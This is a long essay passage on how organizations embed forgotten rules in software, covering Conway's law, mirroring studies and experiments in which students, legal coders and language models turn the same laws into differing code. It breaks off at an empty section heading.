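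Individuals, like organizations, act on habits they never examine. Someone may lock the back door every night because their parents did, without ever thinking about burglars, and still be doing it for a purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes that even beings incapable of intentional action seem to exhibit genuine agency, so requiring reflection on every goal would be too strict. In Latour's comparison of habits with machines, a driver might buckle up out of habit or because a sensor prevents the car from starting until they do, and a policeman watching from outside would see the same result.

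If the driver only wanted to move the car a few feet inside a garage, a driver with the habit could skip the belt, but the car with the sensor still wouldn't start. Pettit draws a related distinction between actions for which others could in principle hold us responsible and reflexes that we necessarily cannot control. A habit seems to be mine partly because I could notice it and stop. I don't need to be aware of it now, but I need some way of becoming aware of it.

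So I think the reply works for some embedded rules and not for others.

The 4.3 is fairly similar to a habit if a complaint or an audit could bring it to light and somebody could then reconsider it. It is more like a limp if the code is so tangled that staff can't find the rule or don't dare to change it. Many forgotten choices are probably somewhere in between, since staff could find most rules with enough time and money.

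Organizations also differ from individuals in who can change a habit, which weakens the comparison. A person who notices a habit can try to drop it. In an organization, a programmer who notices the 4.3 may have no authority to change it, and the manager who has that authority may be unable to read the code.

Denying that a rule is the agency's goal would not excuse the agency. A driver can be responsible for worn brakes without wanting them to fail, and an agency can be responsible for software that underpays benefits without wanting to underpay anyone.

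### Four histories of the same number

The three answers agree in easy cases, such as when managers chose 4.3 for a reason, the staff know and support that reason, and managers keep the number because of it. In the invented histories below, the program also uses 4.3 today, but the answers differ.

| History | Authors' intention | Members' acceptance | Role of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers chose 4.3 to help low-paid workers. Nobody has reviewed it since, and nobody now knows about it. | Helping low-paid workers is still the goal. | Staff accept the program but not this rule in particular. | It still helps some workers, but nobody keeps it for that reason. |
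| The policy was 4.333, but an old machine dropped the last digits. Managers later found out and kept 4.3 to help low-paid workers. | 4.3 was never the goal. | Helping low-paid workers is now the goal. | Helping low-paid workers is now its function. |
| A programmer picked 4.3 without asking. Nobody knows, but staff correct any new program whose results differ from the old ones. | It was the programmer's choice and not the agency's. | Staff accept matching the old results, whatever produces them. | Its function is continuity. |
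| Managers chose 4.3 to match a childcare program, which has since moved to 4.333. Staff know this and grudgingly keep 4.3. | The goal was to match, and 4.3 now defeats it. | Staff accept 4.3 unwillingly. | It converts income but no longer matches anything. |

Even the authors' own intentions can conflict, as in the childcare case. The managers chose the number 4.3, but 4.333 would now better serve their reason for choosing it. A successor who wanted to be faithful to them would probably have to change the number.

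The authors' intentions explain how a rule got into the program, and their authority may be a reason to follow it until somebody reverses it. But an organization can be bound by a rule it no longer has any use for, so those intentions are a poor guide to its present goals. Acceptance by staff and the rule's role in the agency's work are better guides, although staff can support a rule that achieves nothing, and an agency can depend on a rule that none of its staff could state. If nobody knows about the 4.3, it seems most sensible to call it the agency's rule but no longer its goal. It could become a goal again if somebody with authority found it and decided to keep it.

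### Testing a rule in practice

An agency dealing with an old program can ask whether anyone can name, defend and change the rule it contains, and whether they would restore the rule if it were gone. It can do this without first settling the philosophical question of whether the rule is still its goal.

Someone could test whether anyone can name the rule by asking caseworkers and managers how the agency converts $600 a week to a monthly amount, without letting them check the program. If they all say the agency multiplies by 52/12 when the program uses 4.3, they are mistaken about the rule they apply every day. If one contractor close to retirement answers 4.3, the agency can still ask the contractor why.

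A defense has to give a reason, such as a regulation or the need to match another program, for choosing 4.3 over the alternatives. "The system has always done it that way" is a weak defense, but it has some force if applicants have come to rely on the results. A convincing defense shows that the agency could sensibly adopt the rule today, but it is much weaker evidence of why anyone adopted it in 1985. In French's view, it also matters who gives the defense, because a caseworker may have no authority to speak for the agency.

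Changing the rule takes both authority and technical ability. The objection about revision is strongest when a director has the authority but no programmer is willing to change the code. If the law fixes the multiplier, the agency can't change it, but the legislature can, and may still want the multiplier kept.

Finally, suppose an update replaced 4.3 with 52/12 by mistake, and the program began refusing applicants who earn $600 a week. If nobody noticed, that would suggest the 4.3 mattered little to the agency's goals, though it mattered to those applicants. If staff noticed and restored it, they might want to help low-paid workers, or they might only want an automatic test to pass again. To tell these motives apart, it helps to ask whether anyone at the agency would propose changing to 4.3 if the program had always used 52/12.

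## Conway's law and the studies that test it

An organization can also leave traces in how programmers divide its software into parts, and these are harder to point to than a line of code like the 4.3. Suppose one team writes the software for the agency's food program, another writes the software for its childcare program, and the two rarely talk. Each team will probably write its own conversion from weekly to monthly income. A single team writing both would be more likely to write the conversion once and use it twice. Managers thirty years later inherit two copies or one, even if nobody ever discussed which would be better.

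Conway (1968), in *How Do Committees Invent?*, argued that any organization's designs copy its lines of communication. Conway later recalled that the *Harvard Business Review* had rejected the paper because he had not proved his thesis. The computing magazine *Datamation* then published it, and Fred Brooks named the idea "Conway's law" in *The Mythical Man-Month*, his book on managing software projects.

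### Conway's argument

Nobody can assign design work without some idea of what the system's parts will be. A manager at a benefits agency might divide the work into taking applications, deciding eligibility and paying people, and set up a team for each. Conway argued that such a first division already settles part of the design, when everybody knows least about the problem. The organization can't effectively pursue designs that would need close cooperation between people who now have no channel for it. He concluded that no design group is "both organized and unbiased".

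Delegation narrows the choice of designs further. Once a team has the job of building the payment program, it looks for good ways to make payments and stops considering designs in which payment isn't a separate part. The teams could reorganize if somebody thought of a better division, but Conway expected this to be rare, because changing course looks indecisive and abandoning one's own work is painful. Colyer, in *How Do Committees Invent? and Ironies of Automation*, thinks readers often overlook this part of Conway's paper. Colyer reads it to mean that an organization's structure limits which designs its people can think of, and also influences which of those they choose.

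The rest of the argument is about *interfaces*, the points where one part of a system passes something to another. Two parts rarely fit together by chance, so if they work together, their designers must have agreed on what passes between them. Softpanorama's *Conway law*, which reprints the paper, illustrates this with NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter. NASA lost the spacecraft after one team used American units for a key operation and another used metric units.

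Conway expected large organizations to copy their own structure into the systems they design more strongly than small ones do. Eight people can form 28 pairs, but a hundred can form 4,950, and they would get nothing done if every pair kept in touch. Managers therefore restrict who talks to whom. If people mostly talk to their own superiors and subordinates, the lines of communication, and therefore the system, come to resemble the organization chart.

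### A map from parts to teams

Conway put his claim in terms of graphs, which are diagrams of dots and connecting lines. Imagine that the agency's system has four parts. The application form exchanges data with an identity check and with the income calculation, and the income calculation sends its result to the payment program. The Intake team built both the form and the identity check, the Rules team built the income calculation, and the Payments team built the payment program. We can write the name of each team under the part it built:

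```
identity check -- application form -- income calculation -- payment
Intake         -- Intake           -- Rules              -- Payments
```

Merging the two Intake entries leaves a line from Intake to Rules and another from Rules to Payments. According to Conway, the same diagram shows which teams had to talk. Mathematicians call a map that preserves structure in this way a *homomorphism*. If *f(x)* is the team that designed part *x*, then whenever parts *x* and *y* have an interface, *f(x)* and *f(y)* are either the same team or joined by a line. If every part has its own team, the two diagrams are identical. If a team built several parts, the organization's diagram combines them into one and doesn't show how the team divided its work.

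Conway also argued the converse, that if two parts have no interface, their designers have nothing to negotiate and so there is no line between them. This may not hold when a team builds more than one part. The identity check and the income calculation have no interface, but their teams, Intake and Rules, still have to talk about the form. At most, the argument applies to teams like Intake and Payments, which share no interfaces, and even they may talk about other things.

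It is also unclear how much Conway's argument proves. Two teams can build parts that fit together without ever speaking if both follow a published standard. Conway could reply that following a standard counts as agreement, but then the law is nearly true by definition. He conceded in a footnote that the claim might be trivial, depending on how one defines meaningful negotiation. He also offered another reading, that a design group will almost never compromise its design for another group unless it absolutely has to. This reading is a claim about how people behave that could turn out to be false.

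Conway's evidence was a few anecdotes. In one, a contract research organization had eight people to write two compilers, one for COBOL and one for ALGOL, another early language. After estimating the difficulty and time involved, it put five people on the COBOL compiler and three on the ALGOL compiler. The finished COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three. The difficulty of the two jobs may explain the match. If COBOL was harder to translate, its compiler might have needed both more people and more phases.

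### What a test has to compare

Researchers usually test Conway's law as part of a broader *mirroring hypothesis*. *Mirroring* is a match between who communicates with whom in an organization and which parts of its software depend on each other. Colfer and Baldwin (2016), in *The mirroring hypothesis*, illustrate it with three people who each have one task. Bob's task depends on Alice's, and Carol's is unrelated to both. The hypothesis predicts that Alice and Bob will have some tie, such as regular conversations, a shared workplace or a common employer, and that Carol will have no such tie to them. A researcher can test this by marking the dependencies in one grid and the ties in another, then checking whether the marks fall in the same cells.

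A match between the grids doesn't show what caused it. Conway thought that communication shapes the design. At about the same time, the organization theorist James Thompson argued that people whose tasks depend on each other should work in the same group, so the work shapes the organization. Colfer and Baldwin point out that both arguments predict the same correlation. They see mirroring as a way to save attention, since problems are easier to solve when people whose work affects each other can talk readily.

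### The same product from different organizations

If a product's function determines its structure, two organizations that build the same product should divide it in much the same way. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012) tested this in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures* by comparing matched pairs of programs. One program in each pair came from an open-source project, in which scattered volunteers work on code that anyone may read and modify. The other came from a more tightly knit organization, usually a company whose developers worked together at one site. The researchers predicted that the volunteers, who rarely meet, would produce more *modular* software, in which changing one part has little effect on the others.

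They used a tool to find which source files call functions in other files, then followed these calls through any number of steps. From this they calculated each program's *propagation cost*, the average share of its files that a change to one file could affect. Suppose a benefit program consists of a conversion file that multiplies by 4.3, an income file that uses the conversion file, and a letter file that uses the income file. A change to the conversion file could affect all three, a change to the income file could affect two, and a change to the letter file could affect only that file. That is six of nine possible effects, so the propagation cost is 67 percent.

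| Type of product | Open-source project | Tightly knit organization |
|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash, 7.7% | MyBooks, 47.1% |
| Word processor | AbiWord, 8.3% | StarWriter, 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric, 23.6% | StarCalc, 54.3% |
| Operating system | Linux, 7.2% | Solaris, 22.6% |
| Operating system, closer in size | Linux (another version), 7.2% | XNU, 24.8% |
| Database | MySQL, 11.3% | Berkeley DB, 43.2% |

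In every comparison, the tightly knit organization's program had a propagation cost two to six times that of the other program. In Solaris, a change to one file could affect more than 2,400 others on average. If chance alone had decided the result for each of the five types of product, the probability of all five supporting the prediction would have been about 3 percent. The number of direct calls often doesn't explain the difference in propagation cost. Gnumeric had slightly more direct connections between files than StarCalc, relative to its number of files, but those connections led to fewer indirect ones.

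Gnumeric still had a much higher propagation cost than the other open-source programs, so MacCormack and colleagues looked at who had written it. One person had made almost 40 percent of the changes, and four people had made about 70 percent. In the Apache web server, an open-source program with a propagation cost below 1 percent, the top four contributors had made less than 25 percent. Gnumeric's developers were apparently more like a small company team than a scattered community. This fits the hypothesis, but the researchers looked for an explanation only after seeing the anomaly. They also note that the tangled design may itself have driven contributors away, since newcomers had to understand so much of it.

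The same problem affects the whole comparison. Developers who never meet may create fewer connections between parts, as Conway would expect. But a founder may choose a modular design to attract volunteers, or volunteers may pass over programs that are hard to work on, so that only modular ones grow into large projects. MacCormack and colleagues think several of these processes probably operate together. The sample is small, since companies rarely let outsiders see their code, and the programs in a pair were often written years apart. The results are good evidence that function alone doesn't determine structure, but they don't show that the boundaries in any of these programs matched those between particular teams, which is what Conway claimed.

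### Windows Vista and the cost of distance

Another approach is to ask whether an organization's structure predicts where its software fails. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008), Nagappan, Murphy and Basili studied the 3,404 binaries, or compiled program files, that made up Microsoft's Windows Vista. Several thousand engineers had worked on these binaries, which were built from more than 50 million lines of code.

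The researchers calculated eight measures for each binary, including how many engineers had edited it, how many of those had since left the company, the lowest level of the hierarchy at which one manager's staff had made at least three quarters of the edits, and how many parts of the organization had each made more than a tenth of the edits. They used two thirds of the binaries to build a statistical model and the remaining third to test whether it could identify those prone to failure in the first six months after release. They repeated this with 50 random splits and got similar results each time.

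They also compared the organizational model with models based on more traditional measures. In the table, precision is the share of flagged binaries that were failure-prone, and recall is the share of failure-prone binaries that the model flagged.

| Basis of the model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount of change to the code | 78.6% | 79.9% |
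| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Test coverage | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

This is impressive, since most of the organizational measures ignore what the code does. But one of the eight is how often engineers edited the binary, which the model based on code changes also uses. The study also can't show that scattered ownership causes failures, because difficult components may attract help from all over a company and fail anyway. Most importantly for Conway's law, Nagappan and colleagues didn't test mirroring, because they never compared the connections between teams with the connections between binaries. Vista's structure could have been entirely unlike Microsoft's and the results could still have been the same.

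Field studies come closer to explaining why organizational distance might matter. Herbsleb and Grinter studied software teams working in Germany and Britain. According to Nagappan and colleagues' summary, people at different sites had few chance meetings, often didn't know whom to ask about a problem, found it hard to make contact, and had trouble communicating and trusting each other once they did. An engineer in this position might well design the software to avoid depending on the other site, which is the behavior Conway's argument relies on. But one case can't show how often this happens, and the same barriers could also lead teams to build the interface anyway and get it wrong.

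Other researchers have compared communication and dependencies directly. Sosa and colleagues studied a jet engine project and, according to MacCormack and colleagues, found that designers strongly tended to communicate where their parts of the engine met. Mismatches between communication and dependencies were more likely where a dependency crossed a boundary between groups. In a software project, Cataldo and colleagues found that people finished tasks faster when their communication matched the dependencies in the code.

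### What 142 studies found

Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies of mirroring in industries including software, semiconductors, cars, aircraft and construction. Of these, 68 examined whether mirroring was present, and the other 74 examined how well mirrored or unmirrored organizations performed.

Of the 50 studies of firms and industries that tested for mirroring, 35 (70 percent) found it, 11 (22 percent) found it partially, and 4 (8 percent) did not find it. Three of those four were about software, although most of the software firms in the sample were mirrored. By contrast, only 5 of the 18 studies of open collaborative projects, mostly open-source software, supported the hypothesis, while 3 supported it partially and 10 (56 percent) did not support it.

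This result differs from that of the matched pairs, in which open-source software was strong evidence for mirroring, because the studies tested different things. MacCormack and colleagues tested whether scattered communities write more modular software than companies do, and it seems that they do. Many of the studies in the review tested whether people within one project communicate when their code is connected, and often they don't. Of the five supportive studies of open projects, four found that the code was modular and easy to understand, and only one found that communication matched dependencies.

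Colfer and Baldwin suggest that digital tools let people coordinate without the usual ties. In FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, developers in different parts of the world contributed to the same module on the same day. A contributor can read the current code, change it, see the effect, and restore an earlier version if the change does damage. If the tasks are independent enough, the contributor doesn't have to consult the last person who edited the file. Conway assumed that designers have to negotiate their interfaces, but they have less need to when they can read the other side's code and easily test against it.

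I would treat the 70 percent as a sign that mirroring is common in firms rather than as an estimate of how common it is. Colfer and Baldwin counted studies as supporting the hypothesis or not, without measuring how strong the match was in each. Their sample was far from random, as they acknowledge, and it combined studies of communication within a team with studies of which components a carmaker buys from suppliers. Later researchers, including Leo in *Toward a Contingent Model of Mirroring Between Product and Organization* (2019), have studied the conditions under which mirroring holds.

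Firms whose structure mirrored their product's design usually performed well, but in five studies of performance, such firms fell behind when somebody outside invented a better design. The best-known case is the industry that makes photolithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. Established firms had divided their staff into groups to suit the existing machine. They were slow to see the value of designs that linked the same components differently, because no group was responsible for the links.

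### Fifty open-source systems

Gosme (2025) argues in *Causal symmetrization as an empirical signature of operational autonomy in complex systems* that the architecture of a mature open-source project constrains contributors as managers do in a firm. New code has to fit the existing interfaces or it won't run, and automatic tests reject changes that break established behavior. This could explain how the software stays coherent even if the project has few managers and no lines of communication that match the software's structure.

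Gosme analyzed 50 open-source systems, including Linux and the database PostgreSQL, over a combined 11,042 months. The study measures persistence as the share of changed files that still exist at a later date, multiplied by the share of original lines that survive in those files. Gosme then used a *Granger test* to check whether past values of one series help predict another. In young projects, developers' activity predicted persistence better than persistence predicted activity. In mature projects, the two predicted each other almost equally well. The ratio between the two directions rose from 0.71 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect balance, though other passages in the paper give the starting figure as 0.65.

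This finding is consistent with Gosme's argument but leaves most of it untested. The study measures the survival of files and lines, not of the boundaries between parts, and it has no data on who talked to whom. Gosme also stresses that a Granger test shows prediction, not causation. Some outside event could affect both series. The result also depends on where one divides a project's early phase from its mature phase. It holds with cut-offs at 20, 33 and 50 percent, but weakens or reverses at 25 and 40 percent. Gosme takes this to mean that projects mature in bursts, but it could equally mean that the effect is fragile.

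Gosme concludes that open-source systems do satisfy Conway's law, but that the constraint is the architecture rather than the organization. I think this stretches the law too far. If it holds both when teams shape the code and when the code shapes what people do, it is hard to see what evidence would count against it.

### Does the copy survive a reorganization?

Conway argued only that software copies the organization as it is when people build the software, and nearly all of the evidence above bears on that claim. For old software to preserve an old organization, the copy must also remain after the organization changes.

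To test the second claim, researchers would have to record an organization's lines of communication and the dependencies in its software, wait for a reorganization, and measure both again over several years. They would also need to study similar organizations that had not reorganized, because code changes even without a reorganization. None of the studies above did this. MacCormack and colleagues compared particular versions of finished programs. Nagappan and colleagues tracked Microsoft's reorganizations every two weeks during Vista's development, but they used the data to predict failures, not to see whether dependencies changed to match the new teams. Gosme tracked software for years but not the organizations that developed it.

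Colfer and Baldwin's review includes studies of change over time, but mostly of whole industries. In all seven industry studies that tested for mirroring, a more modular technical design appeared first, and the industry then split into more specialized firms. The review also describes aircraft makers whose organization preserved an old product. They kept relying on the working relationships they had formed around an earlier design, which led to flaws that grounded two fleets.

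Almost no direct longitudinal evidence shows that software continues to reflect the structure of an organization that no longer exists, though there are reasons to expect it. MacCormack and colleagues note that software products rarely die, because each version becomes the basis for the next. Components also outlast the groups that work on them. On average, a Vista binary that had shipped in an earlier version of Windows had 31 engineers, only two of whom had contributed to it in Windows Server 2003. The others inherited its boundaries but may have moved them, and these figures don't show how often that happened.

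No number of correlational studies can fill this gap. Suppose the benefits agency merges its food and childcare teams in 1995, when each program has its own income conversion. The merged team might combine the two conversions, so that the code comes to match the new organization. Or it might keep both and put different people in charge of each. If those people gradually stopped talking to each other, the organization would come to match the code again. A researcher who visited in 2005 would find a good match either way. If the team instead kept both conversions while everyone talked freely, the researcher would find a mismatch and count it as evidence against mirroring, even though this is the case that most clearly shows the old organization's structure surviving in the code.

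### Reorganizing teams to get a different design

If organizations copy their structure into their software, managers might choose the software they want and arrange the teams to match. Practitioners often call this the inverse Conway maneuver. Kelly similarly concludes in *Empirical research supports Conway's Law* that, if the law holds, designing software starts with the organization. Conway recommended organizing a design effort according to who needs to communicate. He saw that this was awkward because who needs to communicate depends on the design, and the first design is almost never the best one, so he advised keeping organizations small and flexible.

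Some evidence supports creating a mirrored organization deliberately. In four of the studies in Colfer and Baldwin's review, a system's architect set out to do this, with good results. But management researchers tend to study successful firms, so we don't know how many others tried it and failed.

The review also contains ten studies of firms that divided their organizations too early, assuming the product would divide the same way. In the 1990s and early 2000s, Ford tried to have suppliers design and test whole modules of its cars. But the parts depended on each other in ways nobody had worked out, and the attempt failed. Hyundai moved more slowly and seemed to be succeeding. In software, giving the income calculation its own team doesn't remove the payment program's dependencies on it, and the two teams may take longer to discover them.

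Software can sometimes be restructured without reorganizing the firm. After Netscape released the code of its Mozilla web browser, open-source developers rejected it as too complex. A team at Netscape then made the design more modular while keeping the same functions. Colfer and Baldwin count this among four cases in which a close-knit team inside a firm produced a modular design that didn't resemble the firm. They say such teams had to work against the organization's own tendencies, which suggests that Conway's law describes a tendency rather than a constraint.

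### How structure favors some goals over others

A program's structure, whatever produced it, affects which later changes are easy. Suppose the food, childcare and housing programs each have their own line of code multiplying weekly income by 4.3. If managers want to make food aid alone more generous, a programmer can change one number without touching the other programs. If they want all three programs to treat applicants alike, three teams have to find their own conversions, agree on a multiplier and change it at the same time.

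If all three programs use one shared conversion, a uniform change takes one edit, and the programs can't end up with different conversions by accident. But a special rule for food aid is harder to add, because the programmer has to create an exception and check that it doesn't change anyone's childcare or housing benefit.

Both versions give every applicant the same result today, and neither contains an instruction to prefer uniform treatment or to let each program set its own policy. But if managers ask for both kinds of change over thirty years, and programmers usually have time only for the easier ones, the agency with separate conversions will end up with more differences between its programs. Those differences could have begun with three teams that had offices on different floors, though an outsider might reasonably take them for a policy of independence.

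This effect on goals is an inference from how dependencies work; the studies above don't measure it. Propagation cost supports part of it, since a change that can affect thousands of files takes more checking than one that can affect ten. The photolithography firms show the same pattern. Their division of work suited improvements within each component, and they were good at making those, though they had no policy against linking components differently.

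Later programmers can also deepen an existing division. Softpanorama gives the hypothetical example of two programmers, Joe and Jane, either of whom might have to add features to a component that Joe wrote. Joe would probably extend it, while Jane, afraid of breaking it, would put the new features in a separate component built on top of his. Each choice is sensible, but after enough changes like Jane's, the program's structure reflects who felt able to edit which parts. Similarly, a programmer in housing who is afraid to change the food program's conversion will write another one.

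Conway has more recently suggested applying his law to American poverty policy, by asking how the structures of different governments affect the way they handle jobs, housing, education and health care. Someone who loses a job may need help with several of these at once. If each program has its own office and software, a change within one program needs only that office's approval. A change that treats the person's situation as a whole needs approval from every office, so it can keep failing even if no legislator opposes it.

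This kind of influence is harder to find than a forgotten multiplier. An auditor can search the code for 4.3 and ask who chose it, but the rule that programs should stay apart isn't written in any line of code. Staff couldn't name the rule either, because there isn't one. A better test is to propose two changes of equal value to applicants, one within a program and one across several, and ask the programmers how long each would take.

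## Experiments in which several people turn the same law into code

An agency's software normally contains only one version of each rule. Managers who find the 4.3 in a benefit program can't tell what another programmer would have written, or whether that programmer would have noticed there was a choice. Researchers can find out by giving several people the same law and comparing their programs.

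### One commute and 52 programs

For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and had 52 programmers, working separately, write programs that counted speed limit violations and issued mock tickets. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, the totals ranged from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit, even though a speed limit seems like one of the easiest laws to program.

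The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks to write their programs, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). The speeds came from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius, and the researchers compiled a realistic set of speed limits by hand. They told one group to implement "the letter of the law". A third group worked from a written specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed for accuracy and the researchers also explained aloud. The range of totals covers all 52 programs, so it doesn't show how much the specification helped. The researchers did warn that enforcement code could vary widely without a specification and rigorous testing.

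Some of the variation came from how strictly the programmers read the law. They had to choose between ticketing every violation and tolerating minor ones, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). Most police officers allow drivers 5 to 10 miles per hour over the speed limit. Even with cruise control set to the limit, the car exceeded it on hills, so a strict program would ticket a driver who was trying to comply.

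The programmers also had to decide what counts as one offense. Suppose a sensor takes one reading a second on a road with a limit of 55 miles per hour, and these are ten seconds of driving:

```
54  56  57  56  55  54  56  58  55  53
```

Five readings are above 55, in two separate runs. Several reasonable programs would treat them differently:

| What the program counts as an offense | Tickets |
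|---|---|
| Every reading above the limit | 5 |
| Every unbroken run of readings above the limit | 2 |
| Every run, but runs less than five seconds apart count as one | 1 |
| Every run of readings more than 5 miles per hour above the limit | 0 |

If the sensor took ten readings a second, the program that counts readings would issue about 50 tickets for the same driving, while the other totals would stay the same. The fine would then depend on which sensor somebody bought. An officer with a radar gun rarely has to settle any of this, because radar guns don't give officers a stream of readings. A manager who came across the strictest program thirty years later might think it was a deliberate crackdown, when the programmer had only put the code that issues tickets at the point where the program reads the sensor.

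Programs written for a police force would probably vary less than the students' did. The students had no legal training and could not ask anyone with authority over traffic policy, and some of the differences may have been programming mistakes. But a police force would commission one program rather than 52, so it would not see how much the result depended on the programmer.

Afterwards, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All of them said no, except for one who would accept it if she could build in a secret exemption for herself. They may just have disliked the idea of getting caught. Many of them may also have written a policy they didn't support, in which case their code was a poor guide to their wishes from the day they finished it.

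### Three coders and the Copyright Act

People with legal training also turn the same law into different code. Witt, Huggins, Governatori and Buckley had three legally trained research assistants code parts of Australia's Copyright Act over two weeks in 2020. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, cites their work as evidence that coders diverge unless they first agree on key terms.

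In the first week, the coders had up to seven and a half hours to code four exceptions to copyright, which cover research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and reporting the news. They worked alone and could not talk to each other. The coding language required them to define *atoms*, which are mostly statements that can be true or false, such as "the use is for research", and combine them into if-then rules. At the start of the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on a shared list of key atoms. They then worked alone again, on the sections that define copyright and its infringement.

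The researchers measured similarity by dividing the number of atoms two coders had in common by the average number the two had written. If one coder wrote 40 atoms, the other wrote 60 and they shared 5, the similarity would be 5/50, or 10 percent. The researchers compared rules the same way. They also repeated the calculations after editing the code by hand to standardize capital letters and tenses, remove words like "the", and repair some badly formed rules.

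| Average similarity | Week one | Week two |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Atoms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The jump from 4 to 58 percent is less impressive than it looks, because tidying alone raised the first week's figure to about 40 percent. Much of the original disagreement was therefore about how to write the same thing. In the second week, the coders all started from one list of atoms, so they could be expected to share many of them. The list's small effect on the rules is more surprising. Even after tidying, the coders had fewer than four in ten rules in common, although they built them largely from the same atoms.

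The percentages are weak evidence about coders in general, because there were only three participants and they had already worked together on a larger project. The researchers also changed the provisions between weeks so that the coders would not get too familiar with the text, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the meeting and how much came from the second set of provisions being easier to code the same way.

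Some of the remaining disagreements were harmless. For example, one section gives copyright owners a right over commercial rental but excludes computer programs. One coder wrote this as a single rule containing "not a computer program", while another wrote a general rule and a separate exception that overrides it. The two versions should give the same results.

Other differences between the coders' versions could matter. One coder made "research or study" a single atom, and another split it into several. An Australian court had considered research and study separately, so the single atom leaves out a distinction that a judge might rely on. The Act also lists factors that "shall" be considered in deciding whether a use for research or study is fair. One of the three coders wrote these as ordinary statements instead of obligations, which drops the requirement to consider them.

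The coders left vague phrases such as "sufficient acknowledgment" unresolved and put an asterisk in the description to show that a person would have to interpret them. Later readers can see that the question is still open if they read the descriptions. This only works for words that the coder recognizes as vague. Somebody converting weekly pay to "monthly income", for example, could easily miss the ambiguity and leave out the asterisk.

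The similarity scores compare what the coders wrote, so they don't measure how often two versions would decide a case differently. Programs that share no atoms could still reach the same decision in every case, and a difference in one rule could change the decision for thousands of people.

### Statutes coded by language models

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, compared decisions directly, with language models as the coders. They had nine models each turn ten provisions of European Union law into trees of yes-or-no conditions joined by operators such as AND and OR. After matching conditions that meant the same thing in different trees, they used a solver to search for every combination of answers for which each pair of trees produced different conclusions.

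Of the 360 pairs, 304 overlapped enough for a useful comparison. About half of those disagreed on at least one possible case. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed with the other model in 71 percent of its pairs, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 in 32 percent. Pairs that shared more conditions did not have noticeably fewer cases of disagreement, so a reviewer can't tell from the similarity of two versions whether they will treat people alike.

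One disagreement concerned Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which bans certain systems that infer a person's race from biometric data. The article contains an exception that mentions both lawfully acquired data and law enforcement. Suppose a company sells such a system to the police and the data was not lawfully acquired. In simplified form, the models wrote one of two conditions:

```
exempt if police_use
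exempt if police_use AND lawfully_acquired
```

The two readings of the exception differ only when the first condition is true and the second is false, which is the kind of case the solver finds. In that case, four models would allow the system and four would prohibit it. Legal commentators also disagree about how to read the exception. But an agency that used only one model would have received one reading as an ordinary line of code, with no sign that the other existed.

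Vernie and Grabmair attribute some disagreements to error rather than interpretation. In a provision on unfair contract terms, for example, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 required two conditions where either one should have been enough. They also found a mistake that Kimi shared with another model. Comparing those two versions cannot reveal it, because the method only finds points on which they differ.

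The figure of one half is therefore not an error rate. A pair that disagrees about one very unusual case also counts the same as a pair that disagrees about many common ones. The models had only the text of each article, without the guidelines and court decisions a lawyer would consult. Each model coded each provision only once, so some of the disagreement might have appeared between two attempts by the same model. In the separate task of matching conditions, Vernie and Grabmair repeated their requests five times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was consistent on all three provisions they tried, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave inconsistent answers on Article 5.

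Studies that do report success rates measure different things. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala, a programming language designed for legislation, and 88.8 percent of the code was syntactically valid, meaning it followed the language's grammar. That test would not catch a wrong number, such as a benefit multiplier of 43 instead of 4.3. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) checked answers to tax cases instead. When models had to translate both the statutes and the facts into logic without expert examples, all the larger ones solved at least 10 percent of the cases. That is a low minimum, but the strongest model, OpenAI's o3, did better this way than with any other method.

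Researchers at Georgetown University tested older models on food aid and Medicaid, the American health program for people with low incomes. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes how they gave GPT-4o the policy documents of several states and asked it about the rules. Two reviewers scored the answers from 1 to 5. For food aid, the average accuracy in each state was between 4.2 and 4.8, but completeness was only between 1.7 and 3.2. One answer about Georgia listed an age between 53 and 59 as a criterion for food aid, apparently because the model had confused general eligibility with a work requirement.

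These answers were in English, but omissions would be at least as serious in code. A caseworker who reads a summary may notice that it doesn't mention income, whereas a program without an income test would approve applicants whatever they earn. The researchers concluded that models can help turn policy into code, but that people with outside knowledge have to check the results whenever the logic is complex.

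Bae points out that researchers typically check a model's code against answers from someone who has read the same law, so the code can score well by matching that person's interpretation, even if it is wrong. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), for example, finds that model-written policy rules align closely with human baselines. This is good evidence that the model and the people interpreted the policies the same way, but weaker evidence that they interpreted them correctly.

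Bae instead compared coded rules with what Korean companies had disclosed. Listed companies state each year whether they are small or medium enterprises, a status that affects their taxes and access to public contracts. Bae collected 10,901 of these statements. A version of the rules that Bae coded by hand agreed with the companies in 83 to 86 percent of cases. Adding one transitional provision, which let firms that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until March 2018, raised agreement to 89 to 90 percent. The provision is not in the main text of the law, so a coder who read only the current definition would have missed it.

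The wording also leaves open whether those firms got another three years of grace after 2018. Bae read it as giving them none, and the records matched this reading in 130 of the 189 cases where the choice of reading changed the result. When four language models wrote the rules, giving them the right provisions seemed to help more when Bae graded the results against the handwritten version than against the companies' records. Part of that difference comes from how Bae set up the comparison. The records are not a perfect standard either, because they show how companies applied the law to themselves, and many companies could have misread it the same way.

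### From caseworkers to system designers

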